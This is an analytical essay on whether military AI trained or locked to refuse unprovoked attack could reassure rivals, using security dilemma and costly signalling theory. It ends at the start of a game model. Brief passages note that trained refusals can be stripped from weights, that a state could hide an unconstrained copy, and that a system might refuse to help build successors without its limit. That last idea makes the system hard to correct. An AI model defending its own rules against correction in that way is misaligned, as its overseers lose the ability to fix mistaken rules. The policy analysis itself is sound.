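# Can Military AI That Refuses Aggression Reassure Rival States?

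## The security dilemma and the proposal for AI that refuses aggression

An anti-aggression constraint makes a military AI system refuse to plan or carry out an unprovoked attack while still helping to defend its own state. A government that adopted one could still use AI to watch its borders, shoot down missiles and prepare against invasion, but it would have to start any war without AI's help. The constraint could prevent a war directly, when the system refuses the order, and it could also change how rival governments behave. If rivals believed in the constraint, they might fear the system's owner less and slow their own military AI programmes, or they might decide that the owner lacked resolve and press it harder. Scholars of international relations were debating these two reactions to restraint decades before anyone proposed building restraint into software, and their debate starts from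 the security dilemma.

### How one state's defence becomes another's threat

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe, and they arm in response. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) compares states with householders, who can fit bars to their windows or move to a safer street without alarming their neighbours. States rarely have such options, because much of what protects one country can also hurt another, and no higher authority can enforce a promise of good behaviour.

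The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is the standard example of the security dilemma. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did intend to use its navy against Britain, but the British overlooked that they could take German colonies and merchant ships hostage in any quarrel, as the Germans knew well. Each side's shipbuilding therefore gave the other a reason to build. In 1909, after a scare over the pace of German construction, the British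 government ordered eight large warships in a single year.

This can happen even if neither government wants a war. Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will eat well, but any one of them can ruin the hunt by leaving to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers stag, yet each may chase the rabbit because he suspects that another is about to. In the same way, two governments may both rank mutual disarmament first and being disarmed alone last, and both end up armed. Jervis found this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did. He favoured building, although two railways would leave Britain poorer and no safer. He did not list the case in which neither side built.

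Good information about a rival's current intentions would not remove the problem either, because a government cannot bind its successors, and new opportunities may tempt them. An anti-aggression constraint would be attractive here if it could outlast the government that installed it.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two opposed accounts of how rivalries turn into wars. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) summarize both. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival is frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more, and two countries with small differences move towards war. In the deterrence model, the initial mistake is a concession.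 The rival assumes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes more threats. When the conceding state finally decides to stand firm, the rival does not believe the warning and goes too far. Believers in the spiral model therefore recommend conciliation, while believers in the deterrence model recommend firmness.

Each model is associated with a different war, and Jervis's account of the 1930s shows how the lesson of one war can lead to mistakes before the next. Partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler wanted only to settle some limited and legitimate grievances. They chose a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but Hitler's Germany wanted to expand them.

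The opposite failure is to assume that one's own harmlessness is obvious. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, quoting the Bible's line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis argues that this assumption starts a spiral, because a government that believes its peaceful aims are plain to all will take any objection to its arms as proof that the objector is an aggressor.

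In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (1992) found that the models rest on different assumptions about the rival. He warns that the deterrence model is much narrower than deterrence theory, with which readers often confuse it. The model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, reads concessions as weakness and takes the defender's conduct on one issue as a guide to its conduct on all others. It also assumes that the rival knows the defender has no aggressive intentions toward it. That last assumption matters because a rival that knows it is safe cannot be arming out of fear, so reassurance would not help.

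Glaser refines the idea of the security dilemma by asking two separate questions about the rival: whether it is greedy, wanting to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it feels insecure. Later writers, such as Yoder and Haynes (2020) in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call states hostile or benign. A benign state would rather return another state's cooperation than exploit it, and a hostile state has the opposite preference. For a benign state considering limits on its own military AI, Glaser's second question becomes whether the rival knows that the state is benign. The answers to the two questions give four cases.

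| The rival is | It arms because of | Expected response to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, and knows that the other state is benign | Little; it has no quarrel and no fear | Almost none, as the limit is no news to it |
| Benign, but unsure of the other state | Fear | The spiral model's case: less fear and less arming |
| Hostile, and knows that the other state is benign | Ambition | The deterrence model's case: more pressure, if the limit looks like weakness |
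| Hostile, and unsure of the other state | Ambition and fear | Mixed: less reason to strike out of fear, more hope of gain |

Glaser considers the case in the bottom row, a state that is both greedy and frightened, the most important omission from the older debate. A policy that addresses only such a state's greed will increase its fear. His analysis generally weighs against offensive doctrines when the rival is insecure, though he allows exceptions. He also notes that a purely defensive strategy, adopted by one side without a treaty, has most of the features of a cooperative policy. An anti-aggression constraint is close to such a strategy.

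A rival that is unsure of a state's intentions can misjudge them without being irrational. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) presents the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, and one of its notes explains the mechanism. Suppose Britain thinks Germany may already know that Britain is harmless. New German warships are then some evidence of German ambition, because a Germany that felt safe would have less use for them. Suspicion grows on both sides though neither has reasoned badly. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and classes spirals that stem from security competition separately. The distinction matters for a limit on AI because good evidence could in principle correct a misperception, but if the rival's fear is a reasonable response to what the other state could do, the limit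 has to change what that state could do.

States' motives are hard to establish even a century later. Some historians hold that Germany wanted expansion and provoked the war of 1914 on purpose. Glaser replies that this alone does not discredit the spiral model, since one would also have to show that something other than insecurity drove Germany's interest in war. Policymakers face the same difficulty with less evidence and less time. In "Fear Factor," a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Glaser (2024) notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that the answer is much less simple when the state is insecure.

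### What the two models predict for a limit on AI

Countries already fear one another's AI. *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, pairs the current American National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future of military power" with Vladimir Putin's 2017 warning that the leader in AI will rule the world. Rivals may also see a commercial AI product as a weapon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers took AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

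Suppose that one state unilaterally places an anti-aggression constraint on its military AI, and that its rival believes the constraint is real. On the spiral model, the rival had been building autonomous strike weapons and cyber tools largely out of fear. With less to fear, it can build more slowly, which in turn reassures the first state. On the deterrence model, the rival concludes that the first state is so anxious to avoid war that it has limited its own options. The rival presses its territorial claims harder, keeps building, and discounts the next warning it receives.

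An anti-aggression constraint is in some respects not the kind of concession that the deterrence model describes. According to the MIT notes, concessions are most dangerous when the other side is a conscious aggressor, its demands are illegitimate, it is strong, and the thing conceded adds to its power, making it both more eager and more able to take more. The constraint hands over no territory or weapons and leaves the defence in place, so a rival that attacked would meet the same interceptors as before.

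The state does give up the use of AI in some offensive operations, and Jervis explains why even a peaceful state may want to be able to attack. Where attackers have a large advantage, a state may lose too much by only waiting to be attacked. It has to retake any territory it loses in the first days of a war. An enemy may refuse to make peace until it has lost ground of its own, and the state may have promised to attack anyone who invades its ally. Glaser records a related Cold War argument: proponents of an offensive conventional strategy claimed that the ability to defeat a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would not be enough to deter one.

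How much of this applies depends on how the constraint is worded. A rule against all operations on foreign soil would expose the state, and especially its allies, to the pressure that the deterrence model predicts. A rule against only unprovoked attack would still let the system plan counter-offensives and the relief of allies, so the state would lose little deterrence. But the rival would be less reassured, because a system that can plan a counter-offensive has most of the skills needed to plan an invasion.

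### What the constraint permits, and three ways to impose it

An AI system might help run a country's air defence and also draft plans for its general staff. When missiles approach the capital, the system tracks them, assigns interceptors and fires. Later, when no attack is under way or expected, the staff asks it for a plan to seize a neighbour's main port, including a target list and a timetable for the landing. Under an anti-aggression constraint, the system refuses.

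UN General Assembly Resolution 3314 (1974) defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. The Charter permits force mainly in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it.

A state could impose the limit through a published pledge, a refusal trained into the system, or a lock in hardware or weapons. In a pledge, the government states publicly what it will and will not do with military AI. A pledge is easy to issue, and every rival can read it the same day. But it doesn't change the system, so the government is deterred from breaking it only by the consequences, such as lost reputation abroad or anger among voters.

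To train an AI system to refuse, the developer writes the rule into a model specification, the document that sets out how the system should behave, and then trains the system to comply. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the system's answers and training steers it towards the kind they rate highly. An officer who gives a forbidden order should then be refused the plan. But trained refusals are unreliable. Patell and Guest point out that users have often drawn out behaviour that developers meant to exclude, and that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, can cheaply remove its trained refusals. In most settings that second weakness concerns thieves and pranksters, but here the state that owns the system and holds its weights is the party most likely to want the refusal removed.

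A limit built into hardware or weapons is harder to change than one in software. Patell and Guest discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are proposed mechanisms that would operate on the hardware running the AI and could stop it from having certain capabilities. The designers think these mechanisms might need several more years of development. A cruder approach is to limit the weapon itself. An interceptor without the range to reach a neighbour's territory cannot bombard it, whatever software aims the interceptor. The drawback of physical limits is that they also apply in emergencies their designers did not foresee.

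Patell and Guest similarly distinguish guarantees about an AI system's capabilities from guarantees about its propensities. The first kind means that the system cannot do the dangerous thing, and the second that it could but declines, even when its operator asks it to.

### Who has proposed something like it

Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, fear that if the United States seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, rivals might attack first to prevent it. Such an advantage would let the United States impose its will on rivals without serious risk. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, but a rival's belief in it would be dangerous enough. They therefore look for ways Washington could show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. Reassurance benefits the state that offers it, because it makes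 a war against that state less likely.

One measure Patell and Guest propose is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China, and the specifications would extend that promise to AI systems. Patell and Guest think the clause would have some value as a signal even if people inside the government could get around it fairly easily, and more if institutional rules made it hard to delete. The ambitious version would guarantee that every American AI system always respects sovereignty, which would remove the option of crushing a rival.

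They do not claim that the ambitious version is within reach, and two of their objections go beyond the unreliability of training. First, an AI system that refuses to help attack anyone may still do research in physics or biology that its owner could turn into weapons that need no AI. To close that gap, the system would have to refuse a great deal of useful science. Second, AI systems help build their successors, so a lasting guarantee would need each system to refuse work on any successor that lacked the same limit. A system that defends its own rules in that way is hard to correct if the rules turn out to be wrong, and the same technique could lock in bad rules as easily as good ones.

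Two related proposals come from legal scholarship. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people or institutions they serve. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the idea to treaties. Patell and Guest call their proposal similar to treaty-following AI, since a system that obeys the UN Charter behaves much like one whose specification includes respect for sovereignty.

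These ideas would not reassure a rival equally. The law that binds a government's agents is primarily that government's own, and a legislature can lawfully vote for a war. A law-following system could therefore reassure a rival mainly where domestic law incorporates the ban on aggression. A treaty is a better basis because the rival has signed the same text and has its own interpretation of it. Patell and Guest's sovereignty clause would rule out even a limited border war, since any invasion violates sovereignty, although the wider strategy it serves concerns only threats to another country's survival.

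### Defensive and offensive arms, again

Jervis argued that the security dilemma nearly disappears when states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Peaceful states can then identify one another by what they buy, get warning when a state starts buying offensive arms, and agree to ban them. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish the two kinds. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the effort hopeless because any weapon looks defensive to the person behind it and offensive to the person in front. France's foreign minister concluded that the only way to classify a country's arms was to ask about its intentions. Sir John Simon, for Britain, answered that some weapons clearly belong to one kind or the other even if others are hard to classify, and Jervis largely agrees with him. Forts and fixed guns, for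 example, can't be used to invade another country. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could shoot at a pursuer but could not start a fight.

A planning system has no physical features, such as range or calibre, that mark it as offensive or defensive, and the same model can schedule supply trucks for a defence or an invasion. An anti-aggression constraint therefore has to separate offence from defence in the decision about how to use the system. The closest precedent in Jervis's article is a kind of army. Soldiers who believe that only defensive wars are just would fight badly in a war of conquest, if they fought at all, and a citizen militia may lack both the skill and the will to invade. Such armies are limited by their convictions rather than their equipment. Training an AI to refuse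 aggression is an attempt to give a machine the reliable part of such a conviction. It would meet the French minister's demand in an unexpected way, because the machine's intention would be stored in a file that inspectors might one day examine.

Militiamen, however, generally know whether somebody has invaded their country, whereas an AI system in a command centre depends on information from its operators and sensors. On 24 February 2022 Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine as an act of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and a planning system given the Russian government's version of events might have had no reason to refuse. Unlike Wilson's stern guns, a rule against unprovoked attack requires a judgement about who provoked whom, so it is only as reliable as the system's means of finding out.

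Even permission to defend, which looks like the safest part of the constraint, can alarm a rival. Jervis notes that aggressors use defences too, just as criminals wear bulletproof vests. He points out that Hitler built forts and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. The problem is worse with nuclear weapons. When two states deter each other by the threat of retaliation, each depends on its missiles getting through, and a state that could shield its cities would be free to overturn the status quo. For that reason, some Cold War arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities but accepted them around missile silos. An AI system that refuses every invasion plan and intercepts every incoming missile would comply fully with an anti-aggression constraint, but a nuclear-armed rival might fear it more than one that did neither.

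Jervis asked both whether offensive arms can be told apart from defensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage. An anti-aggression constraint bears only on the first question. Suppose it worked, and rivals could see which military AI systems would refuse to attack. If defence also had the advantage, the result would be the world that Jervis calls doubly stable. If AI made attack much easier than defence, for instance in cyberspace, peaceful states could recognise one another but would still be exposed to any state that declined the constraint. Jervis expected that in such a world, when the attacker's advantage is large enough, even a state content with the status quo may strike first.

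## When restraint reveals intentions: the signalling models

When a state puts an anti-aggression constraint on its military AI, a rival learns about that state's intentions only if a state planning to attack would have behaved differently. Economists worked out this logic before political scientists took it up. In the 1970s Michael Spence used it to explain why employers value degrees. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree is evidence of ability if less able applicants would have found the course too hard to finish, even if it taught nothing useful.

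How much a signal should reassure a rival depends on what a hostile government would lose by sending it. Suppose a benign government spends billions testing whether its command system refuses to plan invasions. If a hostile government would happily spend the same amount to be trusted, the rival has no reason to change its mind. But a limit that barely affects a benign government can be very informative if it would ruin a hostile government's plans.

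Game theorists call these two situations equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which no player would do better by changing course alone. In a separating equilibrium, benign states accept the limit and hostile states do not, so a rival can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds act alike, so the rival learns nothing from their choice.

### Four ways for a signal to cost something

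Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, for example with a public ultimatum that voters will punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by taking an immediately costly step, such as mobilising troops. In his model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real crisis.

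The leaders Fearon describes mostly want to show that they will fight. A state that wants to reassure its rivals has to make attacking, rather than backing down, damaging to itself. It ties its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it attacks, and it sinks costs by giving something up now to look peaceful.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often muddled. Tying hands is a way to commit, and sinking costs is a way to signal. A signal reveals what a state already wants, whereas a commitment changes what it will want later. If the penalty for breaking an anti-aggression constraint were large enough, even a hostile state would keep to it, and its rival could feel safer without learning its intentions. A constraint with a smaller penalty reassures only as far as it reveals something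 about motives.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the state incurs them and in whether they depend on what the state does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of cost.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | What the state pays depends on whether it keeps its word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
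| It pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

Quek's example of an instalment cost is an American nuclear base on an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding and maintaining the weapons is a yearly expense, which Quek puts at about 260 million dollars for one base in Europe. A government can often stop paying its instalments, so this kind of signal may need tied hands to back it up.

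A reducible cost is one that the state pays at once and can recover later. A government that builds bomb shelters spends the money immediately and gets some of it back, in lives and property saved, if it carries out its threat and goes to war. President Kennedy sent this kind of signal during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by evacuating the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. The evacuation did not improve his chances of winning, but it reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war. To reassure a rival, the state must instead recover the cost by keeping the peace, and Patell and Guest adapted this version of the idea to AI.

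### What each form of the constraint costs

A published pledge is purely a tying-hands signal, so it constrains a government only if somebody would punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Congress could increase the political penalty by passing a law that required presidents to consult it before using force, since its members could then object in advance. The law would have to be worded to cover AI-enabled first strikes, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week.

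The research that makes a trained refusal reliable is a sunk cost, and continued testing is an instalment cost. Patell and Guest point out that AI developers and governments want their systems to follow instructions anyway, so this spending is weak evidence of peaceful intent unless the government also announces its purpose. A government could make the refusal harder to remove by restricting access to versions without it, requiring an audit whenever somebody removes it, and making any change to the rules public. Patell and Guest rate the resulting tied-hands costs as minor but not zero.

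A state that builds a lock into hardware or weapons pays to develop and fit it, then pays for upkeep and inspection. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly classes test facilities as sunk costs, and sustained verification and tools that track chips in data centres as instalment costs. A hardware lock also ties the state's hands more firmly than training does, because an aggressor would have to unlock or replace its equipment before using it, and the delay might warn the intended victim.

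The penalty could be automatic. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts power to military data centres if sensors detect that their owner has launched a first strike. They compare it with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint started a countdown, after which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty does not depend on angry voters, but an enemy could trigger it by faking the evidence.

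The closest thing to a reducible cost is a deposit. A government could hand over money and get it back after some years of good behaviour, but a hostile government could wait for the refund and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States could keep many of them in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. This deposit could last indefinitely, and if the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

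| Form of the limit | What it costs the state | Cost type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published pledge | Lost reputation and votes if it attacks | Tied hands |
| Refusal trained into the system | Research and testing, then the trouble of getting round the rules if it wants to attack | Sunk and instalment costs, with loosely tied hands |
| Lock in hardware or weapons | Development, fitting and upkeep, then the delay of unlocking or replacing equipment if it wants to attack | Sunk and instalment costs, with more firmly tied hands |
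| Chips held abroad as a deposit | The chips, if it attacks | Reducible cost |

CSET also lists investment in interpretable AI, whose workings people can inspect, as a reducible cost. This fits Quek's definition only loosely, because an interpretable system benefits an aggressive developer as much as a peaceful one.

### Kydd's game of reassurance

Whether any of these costs would deter a liar depends on what the liar stands to gain. Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He developed the argument in a 2005 book, using a game in which two states choose twice whether to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes gave the game simple payoffs. Cooperating might mean accepting a limit on military AI, and defecting might mean keeping every offensive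 option. Each state knows whether it is benign or hostile, but it knows only the probability t that the other is benign, which is its prior trust.

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The states choose at the same time in round one, see each other's choices, revise their estimates and choose again in round two. The payoffs in round one are the numbers in the table multiplied by α, so if α is 0.5, half as much is at stake in round one as in round two.

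In round two, a hostile state always defects, because defecting gets it 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. A benign state gains 1 by cooperating if the other cooperates and loses 1 if the other defects, so it cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect. When t is below 1/2 and round one has revealed nothing, the result is a security dilemma in which two benign states both defect in round two and get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each.

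Now suppose benign states cooperate and hostile states defect in round one, so every state's type is known before round two. This pattern will last only if neither kind of state wants to switch.

A state that cooperates in round one earns the other state's trust in round two. With probability t, the other state is benign and will then cooperate. Against such a partner, a benign state cooperates and gets 2, while a hostile state that cooperated in round one to hide its intentions defects and also gets 2. A state that defected in round one is not trusted and gets 0. Trust therefore raises the expected round-two payoff by 2t for both kinds of state.

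A hostile state gives up more than a benign one to earn that trust. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the other state does, so its loss is α after applying the round-one weight. A benign state loses 1 if the other state is hostile, which has probability 1 − t, but gains 1 if the other is benign. Its average loss is therefore α × (1 − 2t).

Signals separate when the prize of being trusted lies between the two prices:

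α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t ≤ α

The right-hand part requires α to be at least 2t, or hostile states will copy the signal. The left-hand part requires α to be at most 2t/(1 − 2t) when t is below 1/2, or benign states will not dare to send it. When t is 1/2 or more, a benign state has no net loss from sending the signal, so α has no upper limit.

Suppose t = 1/3 and α = 1. Being trusted is worth 2/3. A hostile state would lose 1 by cooperating in round one, so it defects, while a benign state would lose only 1/3, so it cooperates. If α falls to 0.4, the hostile state would lose only 0.4, so it cooperates too. If α rises to 3, the benign state would lose 1, so it defects as well.

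Yoder and Haynes list the outcome that theory predicts for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Their dollar payoffs are the table's numbers plus one, divided by three, so the same limits apply. They predict separation in five cases: α = 0.8 or 1 when t is 1/3, α = 1 or 2 when t is 1/2, and α = 2 when t is 2/3. All five satisfy the inequality. Two cases fall exactly on a limit. When t is 1/2 and α is 1, a hostile state is indifferent between copying and defecting, and Yoder and Haynes count the case as separating. When t is 1/3 and α is 2, a benign state is indifferent, and they predict that everyone will defect.

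If the first round's stakes are too low, the outcome depends on trust. When trust is 1/2 or higher, hostile states cooperate in round one and cheat in round two. When trust is lower, hostile states only sometimes copy the signal, and benign states only sometimes respond to it. If the first round's stakes are too high, everyone defects in both rounds. The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone always defects, at any level of trust and any stakes. Kydd sets it aside because states that trust each other would have no reason to settle for it. The inequality shows when reassurance can work, but it doesn't guarantee that two suspicious governments will try it.

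The same example shows why spending money is a poor way to look peaceful. Suppose round one is replaced with a fee that each state may pay to be trusted. The prize is 2t for both kinds of state, so a hostile state will pay any fee that a benign state will pay, and payment does not distinguish them. Fearon's sunk costs can make threats credible because a state that cares more about a dispute will spend more on it. With reassurance, however, a hostile state wants to be trusted at least as much as a benign one does. The sunk and instalment costs of testing an AI system or fitting locks to it are fees of this kind. Any evidence of benign intent has to come from the options that the system no longer offers its owner.

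### How much military AI to limit

Critics of reassurance, including Evan Montgomery and Sebastian Rosato, call this a Goldilocks problem. They argue that a cooperative gesture is either so dangerous that benign states avoid it or so safe that hostile states copy it, and that the conditions in between rarely occur. Kydd replies that a gesture of suitable size always exists, however little the two states trust each other. He is right for these payoffs, since 2t/(1 − 2t) is larger than 2t whenever t is above zero. But the gap between the two limits shrinks quickly as trust falls.

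| Prior trust t | Smallest α that hostile states will not copy | Largest α that benign states will risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | No limit |

Small gestures are informative between states that deeply distrust each other because a hostile state gains from faking goodwill only if its partner is benign. If it thinks nine states in ten are as hostile as it is, it doesn't expect its partner to be benign, so it won't give up much to appear benign itself.

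For military AI, α measures how much a state gives up and risks with its first limit, compared with what would be at stake in the fuller cooperation that might follow. A state might apply the anti-aggression constraint to the software that schedules its supply convoys but not to its targeting, cyber and war-planning systems. A hostile state would gladly accept the same limit, so accepting it would prove nothing about the state's intentions. Patell and Guest make a similar point about active shields, weapons built to fire only after an enemy attacks. If shields made up a small part of the American arsenal, adversaries would expect any attack to come from the rest of it.

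A state can also limit itself too much. If it put every military system under a strict constraint that also hampered its defence, while its rival limited nothing, it might lose a war it could otherwise have deterred. At t = 1/3, a benign government will not accept this risk if the first step puts more than twice as much at stake as the later one.

Between these extremes, the room for error depends heavily on trust. A limit with α = 1 separates benign from hostile states at any level of trust from 1/4 to 1/2, so a government may still succeed even if it badly misjudges how much its rival trusts it. Under deep distrust, a limit with α = 0.22 works only if trust lies between 0.09 and 0.11, and no intelligence service can measure trust that finely. Two governments would also disagree by a much wider margin about how much any given AI system matters. The critics therefore have a good practical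 case when trust is very low, though they are wrong that no signal exists. When Yoder and Haynes had students play the game for money, low trust reduced cooperation.

AI may make it harder to set a limit of the right size. Arms controllers can adjust a proposed number of missiles up or down until both sides accept it. But a single general-purpose model might schedule convoys, write code and choose targets, so a limit on that model would cover almost everything and a limit on some other model almost nothing. A state could move in smaller steps by limiting uses instead of models. For instance, it might first rule out using AI for cyber operations against one neighbour's power grid, then add other kinds of attack later. This is close to Kydd's recommendation to build trust on matters of modest importance before moving to greater ones.

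### A limit that leaves defence intact

The strongest argument for an anti-aggression constraint is that it seems to escape the Goldilocks problem. Yoder and Haynes mention investment in mainly defensive technology among the signals that optimists favour, because it restricts an expansionist state much more than a benign one. An AI system that refuses only unprovoked attacks looks like an ideal case, because only an aggressor would want to use it for such attacks.

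The game's payoffs assume that a state loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects. We can call this loss d and suppose that a constraint that leaves defence unrestricted makes it smaller in round one. A benign state then gives up α × [(1 − t)d − t] by cooperating, and a hostile state gives up α × [(1 − t)d + t]. Being trusted is still worth 2t.

| Loss from one-sided restraint (d) | Range of α that separates when t = 0.1 | Range of α that separates when t = 1/3 |
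| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.67 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 to 0.57 | 1 or more |
| 0 | 2 or more | 2 or more |

Protecting the state that restrains itself removes the danger to a benign government, so when d is 0 there is no upper limit, even under deep distrust. But the lower limit rises, because the hostile state no longer risks anything by cooperating either. It gives up only the immediate gains from exploiting a restrained neighbour, and it will accept that loss unless those gains are at least twice what it hopes to take later. At t = 0.1, the smallest informative limit becomes ten times as large as before. This is again the critics' point that safe gestures are safe for hostile states too.

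A constraint that spares defence should be broad. An aggressor could easily copy a token version, but one that covers nearly all offensive uses would be informative, and a benign state could accept it. The table's assumption that an aggressor gains as much as ever by attacking a restrained neighbour favours the constraint. If the neighbour's defences reduce that gain, the aggressor has less to give up, and the limit has to be broader still to be informative.

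In practice, one-sided restraint will cause some loss, because even a rule that allows counter-offensives and the relief of allies can fail. Patell and Guest warn that an enemy might trick an active shield into missing an attack, which would leave it locked when its owner needed it. They think a simpler rule, such as one that stops a weapon from working outside a given area, would be harder to fool, because it depends only on the weapon's location, not on who started the fighting. But that rule would also stop the weapon from supporting an ally outside the area. A state with distant allies might reject it for that reason alone, and if most benign states had accepted it, rivals could mistake the refusal for hostility.

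Kydd's game also omits the deterrence model's warning that restraint can make a hostile rival bolder. A restrained state can lose a round to such a rival, but the game doesn't include the rival's opinion of the state's resolve. A government that fears looking weak has to show resolve as well as peaceful intent. Patell and Guest recall the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that deterrence takes a believable threat if the adversary attacks and believable restraint if it does not. Signals of one can undermine the other. Quek treats civil defence shelters as a way to make a threat convincing, and cites Carl Spaatz, a US Air Force chief of staff, who thought that Soviet shelter-building could be one of the most significant signs of Moscow's intentions. A nuclear-armed state that built shelters while promising peace would confuse its rivals. An anti-aggression constraint should cause less confusion,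 since a government can promise to fight if attacked, and have AI help it do so, without weakening its refusal to strike first.

Timing is a harder problem for the claim that only an aggressor loses by accepting a limit. A hostile state that doesn't plan to attack for five years loses nothing from a limit it can remove in four, and if its lead in AI is growing, it has more to gain by waiting. The limit is a sacrifice only for an aggressor that wants to act now or would find the limit slow or expensive to remove. Under Quek's scheme, a trained refusal on its own, which the owner can quickly undo, should therefore reassure a rival much less than a hardware lock or a deposit.

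Kydd's conclusion that reassurance is possible at any level of trust also depends on benign and hostile states losing equally when the other side exploits them. With AI, a hostile state can avoid this loss by secretly keeping an unconstrained copy of its system for emergencies. Suppose that the copy protects it completely, while a benign state keeps its word and can still lose 1. What the hostile state gives up by cooperating then falls to αt, so α must be at least 2 to stop it from copying the signal. A benign state still accepts an α of at most 2t/(1 − 2t). Both conditions can hold only when t is at least 1/3, so below that level of trust no limit can distinguish the two types of state. If the hidden copy could also plan the attack, a hostile state would give up nothing by imitating a benign one, and the signal would be uninformative at any level of prior trust.

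## When restraint can be faked: models with a growing lead in AI

A government whose lead in AI is growing has good reason to look peaceful, whatever it intends, because rivals that can hurt it today may be unable to in a few years. If it hopes to dominate them, its best course is to accept the limits they ask for, avoid quarrels and wait. In the deterrence model, showing restraint is usually risky, but in this situation trusting a rival's restraint is risky too. If rivals relax when they see an anti-aggression constraint, an aggressive government would use the time to become strong enough to drop it.

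Patell and Guest distinguish two problems. The power shift problem is that a signal sent today has to reassure the rival about a future in which the sender is much stronger. A state's good behaviour while others can punish it is weak evidence of how it will behave once nobody can punish it. Penalties may also lose their force, since a fine that would hurt now might be trivial after AI has made the country many times richer. The type shift problem is that a state's aims can change when new people take office or current officials change their minds. No official has ever held power on this scale, so rivals may assume that it would corrupt whoever got it. Kydd's game leaves out both problems, because each state's type is fixed and neither side grows stronger between rounds.

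### A game with a war in the middle

To study the power shift problem, Patell and Guest adapted earlier models by Fearon and by Robert Powell, a political scientist who studied how shifts in power lead to war. In their game, one state is on course for a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Its rival does not know whether it is restrained or aggressive. The game has three steps:

1. The leading state, which knows its own type, chooses a signal of size m.
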